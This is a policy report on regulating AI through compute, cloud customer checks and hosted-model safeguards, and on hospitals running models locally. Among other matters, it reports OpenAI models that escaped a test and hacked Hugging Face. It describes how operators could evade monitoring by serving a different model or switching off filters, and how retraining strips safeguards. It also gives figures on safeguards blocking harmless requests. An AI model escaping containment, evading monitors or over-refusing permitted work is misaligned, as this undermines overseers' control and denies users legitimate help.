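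The number could still change, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. American policy has therefore moved towards controlling access to chips, with less emphasis on the models that run on them.

### Microsoft's call for mandatory screening

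Microsoft returned to the subject on 8 December 2026 with a blog post by its president, Smith, titled *AI safety can't wait* (2026), and a longer policy paper. Smith wants the US government to require cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes checks on access to "frontier-scale compute" and on special access to a model's high-risk capabilities. Providers would identify the customer, find out who ultimately controls the access, and watch for signs of misuse or attempts to evade the checks. The checks on special access mainly concern companies that offer finished models, whose duties the next section covers.

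*Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, a summary of the blog post from the IT firm KBY Technologies, reports that Microsoft bases the checks on anti-money-laundering rules and would extend the checks to intermediaries. This should make it harder to hide behind a reseller. Microsoft already screens customers on Foundry, its AI model platform, in proportion to the risk. It hopes Congress will pass a law in the first half of 2027, but the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto it.

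Unlike the 2024 proposal, Microsoft's plan would cover Americans as well as foreigners, but it would focus on the riskiest customers. That focus fits the company's earlier objections to collecting data from everyone. The main uncertainty is what counts as frontier-scale, because a limit of 20,000 chips would affect only a handful of companies and a limit of 760 would affect many more.

Critics argue that such rules favour large firms. Microsoft has lawyers, security staff and a screening system, while a small competitor with a few thousand chips would have to hire such staff and build or buy such a system. KBY Technologies expects people to read the proposal as "both a safety argument and a competitive one". Microsoft responds that large providers should share their tools with smaller ones. That would reduce the cost but could leave small providers dependent on a competitor's software.

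Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their version covers only providers with large AI clusters and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A company doing business at that scale can probably afford a compliance team. The argument weakens as the limit falls, and it barely applies to competition between countries. The November export rule, for instance, introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so a large American cloud company can expand in Singapore more easily than a local one.

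### Privacy and legal limits on disclosure

Cloud providers generally promise in their contracts not to access customer data without permission, except to keep the system working or when the law compels them. A duty to record how many chips a customer used is compatible with this promise, but a duty to inspect the customer's training data would break it unless a law overrode the contract.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify how companies use chips, why anyone should trust the verifiers and how they would keep the information secure. A regulator that collected reports from every provider would know which companies were training large models and roughly when they might finish. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Bernabei and colleagues therefore recommend collecting only a few critical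 facts, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold.

Privacy law protects individuals more than companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts the use of personal data more than the use of data about a business. This is one reason Heim and colleagues focus on a small number of corporate customers. But they warn that detailed measurements from inside a machine could expose something about the customer's data.

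The objection is stronger for the 2024 proposal, because it would require providers and resellers to collect home addresses, payment details and login times from individuals who had done nothing unusual. The proposal limits who may see the records and requires safeguards such as encryption, but every provider and reseller would still hold a large store of identity data, which is a target for thieves.

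### Providers abroad and companies that own their chips

A customer who wants to avoid American checks can rent from a provider in another country. For this reason, Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on other governments joining. Microsoft also wants a common international baseline, so that criminals cannot exploit the country with the weakest checks.

Countries may be slow to agree. France's AI Commission complained that Executive Order 14110 would reinforce American dominance by slowing the development of AI elsewhere. Bernabei and colleagues point to nuclear power as an example. Seven years passed between the first American proposals for international control in 1946 and the speech that started serious negotiations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took another four years to come into force.

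The November rule avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to American chips anywhere in the world, whoever owns the data centre. As long as most providers depend on those chips, the United States can set conditions without a treaty. The rule does not cover Chinese data centres that use Chinese-made chips, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to build more of them.

Google and Meta can train models on their own chips in their own data centres, so no outside provider has billing records or a reason to check what they report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to such companies, with no exemption for "internal" work. That makes sense legally, but a company that verifies its own training run is still reporting on itself. A provider with a large investment in its customer has a similar but milder conflict of interest.

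For these companies, a regulator would need its own inspectors or an independent auditor. The scheme is most useful when a developer rents from a company with no stake in its success. Many smaller AI companies probably do, but Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

### Small customers who only run models

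A hospital that rents 15 H100s to run a trillion-parameter model uses about 238,000 TPP, or 2 percent of the limit in the November rule. A scheme limited to frontier-scale compute would exclude the hospital, as Heim and colleagues intend.

The same scheme would also miss a criminal who rents eight H100s and loads GLM-5.2 to look for weaknesses in company networks. At $2 an hour for each chip, this costs $384 a day. To the provider, the job would look much like a small business's chatbot. The model has already been trained, so there is no training run to detect. The provider also cannot tell which model is on the machine without looking at the customer's files.

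Smith has presented KYC as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, according to The News International. It could help if someone rented thousands of chips to retrain such a model or run it at large scale. But to identify the criminal with eight chips, providers would have to check ordinary customers too, which would reduce privacy about as much as the 2024 proposal.

Basic identity checks on every customer might still help after an attack, because the police could ask the provider who had rented the machine, although a careful criminal would use a false name and a stolen card. Providers can investigate a few very large customers thoroughly, and even commission intelligence reports on their owners, but they can hardly do this for everyone who rents a single server.

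## Duties on companies that offer models as a service

A company that hosts its own model handles every question and answer, so it can refuse one request without cutting off the customer. Lawmakers can therefore require more of it than of a company that only rents out machines and does not handle these exchanges.

### The path of one request

An engineer might ask Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to look for ways into a company's network, either to test an employer's defences or to prepare a theft. Anthropic can act at several points between the request and the response.

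The large providers link each request to a customer's account, but *Beyond Training* notes that this falls short of a full know-your-customer check. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances, so it may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card.

Usage limits slow down someone who wants to attack thousands of companies, but hardly affect someone who needs one good answer. A determined attacker can also open several accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier for software developers allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day, and its fourth tier allowed up to 10 million a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. OpenAI raises its limits as customers spend more, in steps from $5 to $1,000, but spending reflects a customer's budget more than their intentions.

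The provider can then filter the request with a classifier, a separate program that checks whether the text concerns a dangerous subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. The engineer still gets an answer, but from a less capable model.

If the request does reach Fable, the model may refuse it because of its training. Output filters can check the answer, and Anthropic can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. When the model works as an agent that runs programs or edits files, other controls restrict which tools it can use, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) limits the damage it can do.

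Providers can check logs for misuse after a model has responded. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. A reviewer might notice that twenty harmless-looking questions together amount to a plan for a break-in. But the logs may also contain trade secrets or medical records, and *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual questions to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting. Anthropic is preparing a compromise for businesses, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems.

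If the engineer turns out to be a thief, Anthropic can slow, suspend or close the account. It can also change the service for all customers, as it did when it adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless questions. When Fable 5 became unavailable after its launch in June 2026, customers could only wait for Anthropic to restore it.

Many customers reach Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead, which puts a second company between them and Anthropic. Google, for example, checks for suspected child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Anthropic's models, separately from Anthropic's own filters. Lawmakers who put duties on "the provider" therefore have to specify which of the two companies must keep the logs and report misuse.

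### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 together with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. An engineer whose employer passes Anthropic's checks can ask Mythos a question that Fable would have passed to Opus 4.8.

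This arrangement works only while Anthropic holds the weights. The classifiers and the switch to an older model run in separate software, on servers that Anthropic controls or supervises. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without that software.

The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. When the first pair of models came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. In a million sessions, that could be almost 50,000 interruptions, and it is unclear how many of those users meant harm.

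Anthropic has since reduced false alarms, but it still deliberately accepts some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the September versions, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. Fable 5.1 would look for weaknesses in source code for any user, but its classifiers still blocked some harmless or borderline requests.

A training-compute threshold cannot distinguish between two products built from one set of weights, because the training was the same. A test of Fable measures the model and its filters together, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that hidden filters can give users a false impression of how a model performs. A regulator would need to test the model without its safeguards to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, and to test Fable as Anthropic offers it to find out what the public can do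 with it.

### Twenty ways to govern a model in use

Many of these controls already exist for commercial reasons. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by the computer scientist Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines 20 mechanisms that act at inference. Six monitor what a service does, seven help verify what its operator reports, and seven enforce limits.

Ansari compared academic proposals with documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon, as they stood on 22 May 2026. The readiness scale comes from the companion paper on chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating.

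Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms build on technology already in commercial use. These include all seven enforcement mechanisms, such as output filters, usage limits and suspension, but only four of the seven verification mechanisms. Of the remaining five mechanisms, two need integration work that might take two or three years, two need research and one is speculative.

A technical basis is less than a working control. Output filtering counts as ready, yet the four companies do it in quite different ways:

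- Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers.
- OpenAI has a free moderation service, which software developers have to call separately.
- Google lets customers set the strictness for four kinds of harmful content, and adds some fixed filters.
- Amazon sells filters that customers configure.

A law that required only "output filtering" could leave much of the decision to the customer, who may be the person the filter is meant to stop.

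Ansari also assessed whom each mechanism would stop. The adversaries have four roles, each with low, medium or high capability, where high means roughly the resources of a state. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against dishonest users and dishonest service operators.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
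| Operator of the service | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The controls work best against ordinary customers with bad intentions and are much weaker against the company that runs them. An operator could show inspectors one model and serve another, or switch off the filters after a test. A state that runs models in its own data centres avoids the commercial providers' logs and filters. Against an operator of that kind, 17 of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate and the other three were only partly effective.

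Proof of which model is answering would help most against dishonest operators. Confidential computing, the sealed-off processing that Heim and colleagues recommended to cloud providers, could supply it. Google and Amazon already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four companies offered it with their hosted models in May. *Beyond Training* predicts that offering it will take two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. A legal requirement might therefore achieve more than additional research funding.

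The ratings are less reliable than the count of 15 suggests. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person checked only seven. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.74 with partial credit for near-misses and 0.53 without it. With so few ratings, changing one would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

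Nobody rechecked the ratings against adversaries, and some look odd. Confidential computing is rated adequate against an operator of medium capability but not against a weaker one. Reports of capability tests are rated adequate against someone who retrains a model to remove its safeguards, even someone with a state's resources. The paper calls this rating doubtful, because such a person could skip the test or submit a different model. The broad pattern that protection falls as the adversary gets stronger is more believable than any single rating.

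### Rules that depend on the number of users

Lawmakers also have to decide which providers to cover, and one option is to count their users. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the European Commission designates such a service, its provider must assess the risks to society every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

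The Act does not mention chatbots, and they fit its categories poorly. An online platform spreads its users' posts to the public, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private. ChatGPT's web search looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported that the search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

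The Commission can more easily regulate a chatbot that is part of a service it has already designated. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into the social network X over its built-in chatbot, Grok. The duty to assess risks applies to X as a whole, so the Commission did not first have to decide whether Grok was a platform.

Basing duties on the number of users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each user has one conversation a month. A service with 45 million users would then endanger about 4,500 people a month, while one with 45,000 users would endanger four or five. The company with more users can also better afford an audit.

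User numbers also give governments a basis for regulating foreign services. Most countries have no data centres that could train a frontier model, so they have no training runs to regulate. *Beyond Training* cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that such countries can mostly govern only how people use AI. They can, for example, set conditions for a foreign chatbot with millions of local users.

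But the number of users is a poor guide to what a model can do. Mythos has far fewer customers than Fable because Anthropic vets them, yet it is the version with looser safeguards. It would never come near 45 million users, even if one of those customers could do enormous damage with it. A small start-up with a dangerous model and 10,000 customers would also fall below that threshold.

### Rules that apply to the company

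*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes instead that the law regulate the largest AI developers as companies, much as financial regulators supervise a bank as well as its individual loans. The law could cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. These companies might have to protect their model weights from theft, manage the risks of their research and let outsiders check their work.

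The main reason to regulate companies rather than individual models is that many risks do not belong to a particular model. Poor security and a culture in which staff are afraid to report problems endanger every model a company has. Rules for companies also continue to apply when better tools or more reasoning time make an old model more capable. Applying the rules only to companies that spend above a threshold exempts universities and small start-ups.

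One objection to a spending threshold is that small firms can build dangerous models. Suppose the rule applied only to companies that spend at least $1 billion a year. At the rental price used earlier, the chips for DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost about $5 million. Even if staff, data and failed experiments made the whole project 20 times as expensive, it would cost only a tenth of the threshold. A specialised biology model could cost even less.

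Lawmakers could keep the rule for companies and add a test of the model's abilities. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a small company avoids them however capable its model is. A law that applied to developers that met either the company threshold or the ability threshold would cover that company. But regulators would then need a way to find small developers and test their models, which is harder than checking spending and revenue in company accounts.

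I expect rules on companies to work best for the few firms at the frontier, because they are the first to face new dangers and have the staff to study them. Such rules do little about a smaller firm's model that reaches the same abilities six months later.

### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals for frontier AI that were before the US Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

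| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What it mainly regulates | How developers assess and manage risk | The release of a model | Development, internal use and release |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
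| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to regulating the company. Republican congressmen Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It set duties according to the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was also meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, whereas Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

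The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Fable and Mythos arrangement would complicate licensing, because the regulator would have to decide whether one approval covers both versions and whether a company needs a new one when it loosens a filter.

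The SAFE AI Act would impose the most extensive duties. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally or externally, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. CAISI, the government body that tested GLM-5.2, could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research.

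Giving the government more power also makes oversight depend more on its skill. CAISI would need people who understand frontier models well enough to set a sensible limit, and AI companies compete for the same people. Independent testing may be easier to expand, but testers have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them.

When duties take effect may matter as much as what they require. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking ability, as AISI measured in July, they will match today's best closed models at least 11 months before those measures begin.

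The White House can act faster than Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But a later administration could presumably drop that demand more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can finish a model and use it only inside the company, for example to write software or run experiments. Such a model has no customers to verify or public users to count. If a law requires approval before release, the developer can delay applying indefinitely.

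The number of people using a model is an especially misleading measure of scale when a company uses the model internally. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies that each take on part of a task. A hundred employees with such a model could have 100,000 agents at work, with access to the company's code and perhaps to the weights of its next model. If the agents made a serious mistake, or someone misused them, there would be no outside customers to notice.

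The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so checks on public users' accounts would not have stopped them. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that companies had not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

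Companies examine some of these risks themselves. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents. It also judged that the model was still far less capable than the company's human researchers. But Anthropic published that assessment with a model release. If a company releases nothing, outsiders may have to wait much longer for an assessment.

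Some laws already partly cover companies' internal use of models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give the state government summaries of the risks from internal use. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's finding that the EU AI Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out in detail how regulators would enforce this while the models are running.

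A monitor inside the company could check more than someone who only reads a written summary. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them. The SAFE AI Act would send in government evaluators instead. Monitors or evaluators could see a model before the company announced it, if the company had to tell them it existed.

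Defining when internal use begins is the hardest part. Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and they try many unfinished versions during training. If every trial needed a government test first, research would become very slow. If the duty began only when the company called the model finished, staff could use an "experimental" version for months without a test. A workable rule could start when a model gets access to the company's real code, its network or the internet, because its mistakes can then do damage outside the test.

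## Hospitals and other organisations that run models on their own hardware

Duties on cloud companies do not cover a hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own server, but health regulators still have authority over the hospital. They already license and inspect hospitals and decide which medical software can be sold. Their rules depend on what the software is for, so the rules apply whatever hardware it runs on.

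### Why organisations keep models on-premises

Hospitals and other organisations usually run models on their own hardware because their data is confidential. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), three neurosurgeons in Beijing, call data privacy and security paramount in medicine. A hospital may have to remove identifying details from patients' notes before sending them to another company. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) write that Chinese hospitals ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek locally partly because this step is difficult and partly because of government policy.

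A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, and the hospital can link it to its own records without giving an outsider access. Banks and ministries run models locally for much the same reasons.

Lv and colleagues estimated what each version of DeepSeek-R1 would cost a Chinese hospital. The smaller versions are distilled from the full model.

| Parameters | Suggested hardware | Yearly cost in yuan |
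|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | One RTX 4090 gaming card | 100,000–300,000 |
| 70 billion | One A100 data-centre chip | 400,000–1,000,000 |
| 671 billion | Eight A100 chips | At least 2,000,000 |

The paper's estimate of 160 GB of chip memory for the full model looks low, because 671 billion parameters take about 336 GB even at 4 bits each. Eight 80 GB A100s could hold a 4-bit copy but not an 8-bit one. One of the paper's authors also works for a company that builds such systems for hospitals.

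The hospital gains privacy but loses the provider's monitoring, updates and technical support. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, which tested models on turning text into cause-and-effect diagrams, shows why support matters. One program for running local models ignored the required answer format without warning, so every answer failed until the researcher added an explicit instruction. The researcher also excluded DeepSeek-R1 from the main comparison because it would not run reliably. A hospital would need an employee or contractor who could find and fix such faults.

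The best local model passed 77 percent of the diagram tests and the best cloud model 89 percent. On a harder task with inputs of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, local models passed at most half of the tests, partly because the computer ran out of memory. A long patient record could cause the same problem, although these tasks were not medical.

### A chatbot, a server and a scanner

A doctor's request for a list of medicines can go to a cloud service or to a language model on the hospital's server. Hospitals also use AI built into machines, such as CT scanner software that marks possible tumours. The scanner is in the hospital, but its manufacturer trained the model, tested it before sale and controls the updates.

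| | Cloud chatbot | Language model on the hospital's server | Software in a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The provider | The hospital | The manufacturer |
| Who sees the requests | The provider | The hospital | The hospital, and the manufacturer if it has remote access |
| Declared purpose | Usually general | Whatever the hospital decides | A specific medical task |
| Who tests it for that task | Possibly nobody | The hospital, if anyone | The manufacturer |

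Medical law regulates the scanner's model most strictly, even though the model may be tiny and may have been trained with a small fraction of the compute set by any training threshold. A chatbot with a trillion parameters may fall outside medical law entirely if its developer never offers it for medical use.

This worked fairly well while medical AI was mostly built into devices. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a study of Chinese law, describes how models like DeepSeek are now used at every stage of care, from sorting patients before diagnosis to following up with them afterwards. One model on a hospital server can do a dozen jobs, only some of which would make it a medical device.

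### How the FDA decides what is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

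1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and similar equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, for example by making recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software.

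The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) makes clear that the scanner software fails the first criterion. A tool that gives advice directly to patients fails the third. A tool that lists the medicines in a patient's notes probably meets all four, because the doctor can compare the list with the notes.

Suggesting a diagnosis is harder to classify. A language model can give reasons for its answer, but they may not reflect how it reached that answer, and the doctor cannot inspect the text it learned from. Another law firm's analysis, McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, therefore warns companies to consider whether clinicians have enough information about the training data to carry out the review. Running an open-weight model locally usually does not solve this, because the hospital has the weights but not the training data.

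The January 2026 guidance loosened the rules a little. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the FDA now more readily accepts software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, and some of the new examples may affect tools that use language models to write summaries. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. Companies therefore have to work out for themselves how it applies to a model that can answer almost anything.

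Whether the FDA treats a model as a medical device depends largely on what the seller claims. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labels or marketing can bring even low-risk software under the FDA's oversight. A developer that publishes a model for general use is probably not selling a medical device, but a company that sells the same weights to hospitals as a tool for diagnosing sepsis probably is. A hospital that sets up the model for its own doctors is the least certain case, because it makes no sales claims and the FDA regulates products rather than the practice of medicine.

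An updated model may behave differently from the version the FDA reviewed. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers ask for approval of planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application for each one. A scanner company can plan like this because it controls the model. A company that builds its product on someone else's cloud model may not know when that model will change, whereas downloaded weights stay the same until someone replaces them.

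### European rules and the new dates

EU device law also starts from the manufacturer's intention, and Manis (2026) stresses in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l’intelligenza artificiale* that it relies exclusively on the purpose the manufacturer declares. EU law is stricter than American law about software that suggests diagnoses, since it has no general exemption for tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. Such software normally needs assessment by an independent testing body.

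The EU AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety part of one, if device law requires an independent assessment. It also includes AI for listed sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, scoring people for loans and triaging emergency patients. A bank that scores loan applicants with a small model on its own hardware therefore falls under the same rules as one that uses a cloud service.

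The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, has most of the duties. The business federation FEDIL lists these as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment. A hospital that deploys the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

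None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

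Medical devices may become exempt from much of the AI Act before the second date. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law, and the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German association of testing bodies, TÜV-Verband, warns that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, which is a reason to treat the warning with some caution but not to dismiss it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

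Device law continues to apply in the meantime, but it allows a hospital to make a device for its own patients without the usual independent assessment if the hospital documents the work, does not pass the device to another organisation and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model might use this exception. The AI Act's test for devices depends on whether an independent assessment is required, so it is unclear whether a tool made this way would count as high-risk.

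### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China has the best-documented case of hospitals adopting an open-weight model. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 DeepSeek deployments at 48 of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals by late June 2025, based on a search of the hospitals' websites and WeChat accounts. The first dates from 10 February, the month after DeepSeek released R1, and within a month there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals.

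At least 37 of the 58 deployments ran privately, and the hospitals did not describe the set-up of the other 21. Lv and colleagues found that ten early adopters outside the top 20 hospitals all ran DeepSeek locally too. Four used only the 32-billion-parameter version and two used the full model. Early adopters are probably better equipped than the average hospital, so these ten are weak evidence of how many others could do the same.

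The hospitals gave DeepSeek serious work:

| Use | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Helping to reach a diagnosis | 35 |
| Writing clinical documents | 29 |
| Arranging appointments | 28 |
| Recommending treatment or medicines | 23 |

Hospitals mentioned a prior assessment for only 21 of the 58 deployments and gave results for 13. No hospital explained its methods or described its test cases. Only five deployments came with a public account of the risks and how the hospital would address them. These counts come from public announcements, so some hospitals may have tested carefully without reporting it, but patients and outside researchers cannot tell which ones did.

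Jiang and colleagues found 27 published studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, but 22 used simulated cases and none evaluated a system that one of the hospitals had deployed. Inappropriate recommendations were reported as a risk in 13 of the studies but for only one hospital deployment.

The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. A model that gets 17 of 21 cases right scores 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 92 percent. A study of that size is too small to distinguish a good local model from a slightly better cloud model. Even a large, well-designed study of R1 would not establish how well a hospital's compressed copy performs, since compression sharply lowered the accuracy of some models in the Finnish test described earlier.

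### Who answers for an error

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on its own discharge letters and uses it to list patients' medicines. The model leaves a blood thinner off one patient's list. The doctor does not notice and prescribes a drug that interacts with the blood thinner, and the patient has a serious bleed.

The patient will probably hold the hospital responsible first, because it treated the patient, chose the model, altered it and decided how much to test it. The doctor may share the blame for not checking the notes, although a hospital that introduces a tool to save reading time cannot reasonably expect its staff to reread everything. A contractor that installed the system may be liable under its contract. The model's developer has no contract with the patient, and often its only contract with the hospital is a licence that disclaims liability.

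To find the cause, investigators could run the same notes many times through the original weights and through the altered copy. If only the altered copy drops the blood thinner, the extra training probably caused the fault. If both do, the fault was there from the start, and investigators would have to ask whether the hospital should have found it. They need the original weights, the settings and the logs, so a hospital that overwrote them has destroyed evidence, perhaps unintentionally.

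The law does not clearly divide this responsibility. In China, the Civil Code makes a hospital liable if it or its staff are at fault. A patient harmed by a defective medical device can also claim against the manufacturer, but that may not help if the model was never registered as a device. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Hacker (2026) describes the legal implications of modifying general-purpose models as "highly uncertain".

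The EU AI Act has two separate tests for whether the hospital takes over the developer's role. Under Commission guidelines, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, whoever modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit would be:

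3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, a server with eight H100s would need about 11 years of non-stop training to reach that, so a hospital will practically never become a model provider this way.

An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware can far more easily become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act gives that role to anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, even without further training. A hospital that instructs a downloaded model to suggest diagnoses could then have to meet all of a provider's duties, including documenting a model whose training data it has never seen.

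### The argument over downstream developers

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask what the law should require of downstream developers, people who modify a model made by another company (the upstream developer). Modifying a model includes training it further and "scaffolding", which means building programs around it. A hospital that links a model to its records may therefore be a downstream developer, but one that uses the model unchanged is not.

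One concern is that modifications can undo the upstream developer's safety work. Further training can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and sometimes by accident, even when the new data are harmless. It can also make a model more capable. In one study, most of the improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

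Governments could regulate the upstream developer, for instance by requiring it to test how others might alter its model. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But the developer cannot foresee every change, and many possible duties, such as monitoring customers or revoking their access, are impractical once the weights are public. Regulating downstream developers directly would let the authorities act against a dangerous modification, but the rules would have to cover thousands of organisations, many of them small and without full information about the model. Governments could avoid that burden by leaving the matter to the courts, though victims may struggle to prove who was careless, and compensation comes only after the harm.

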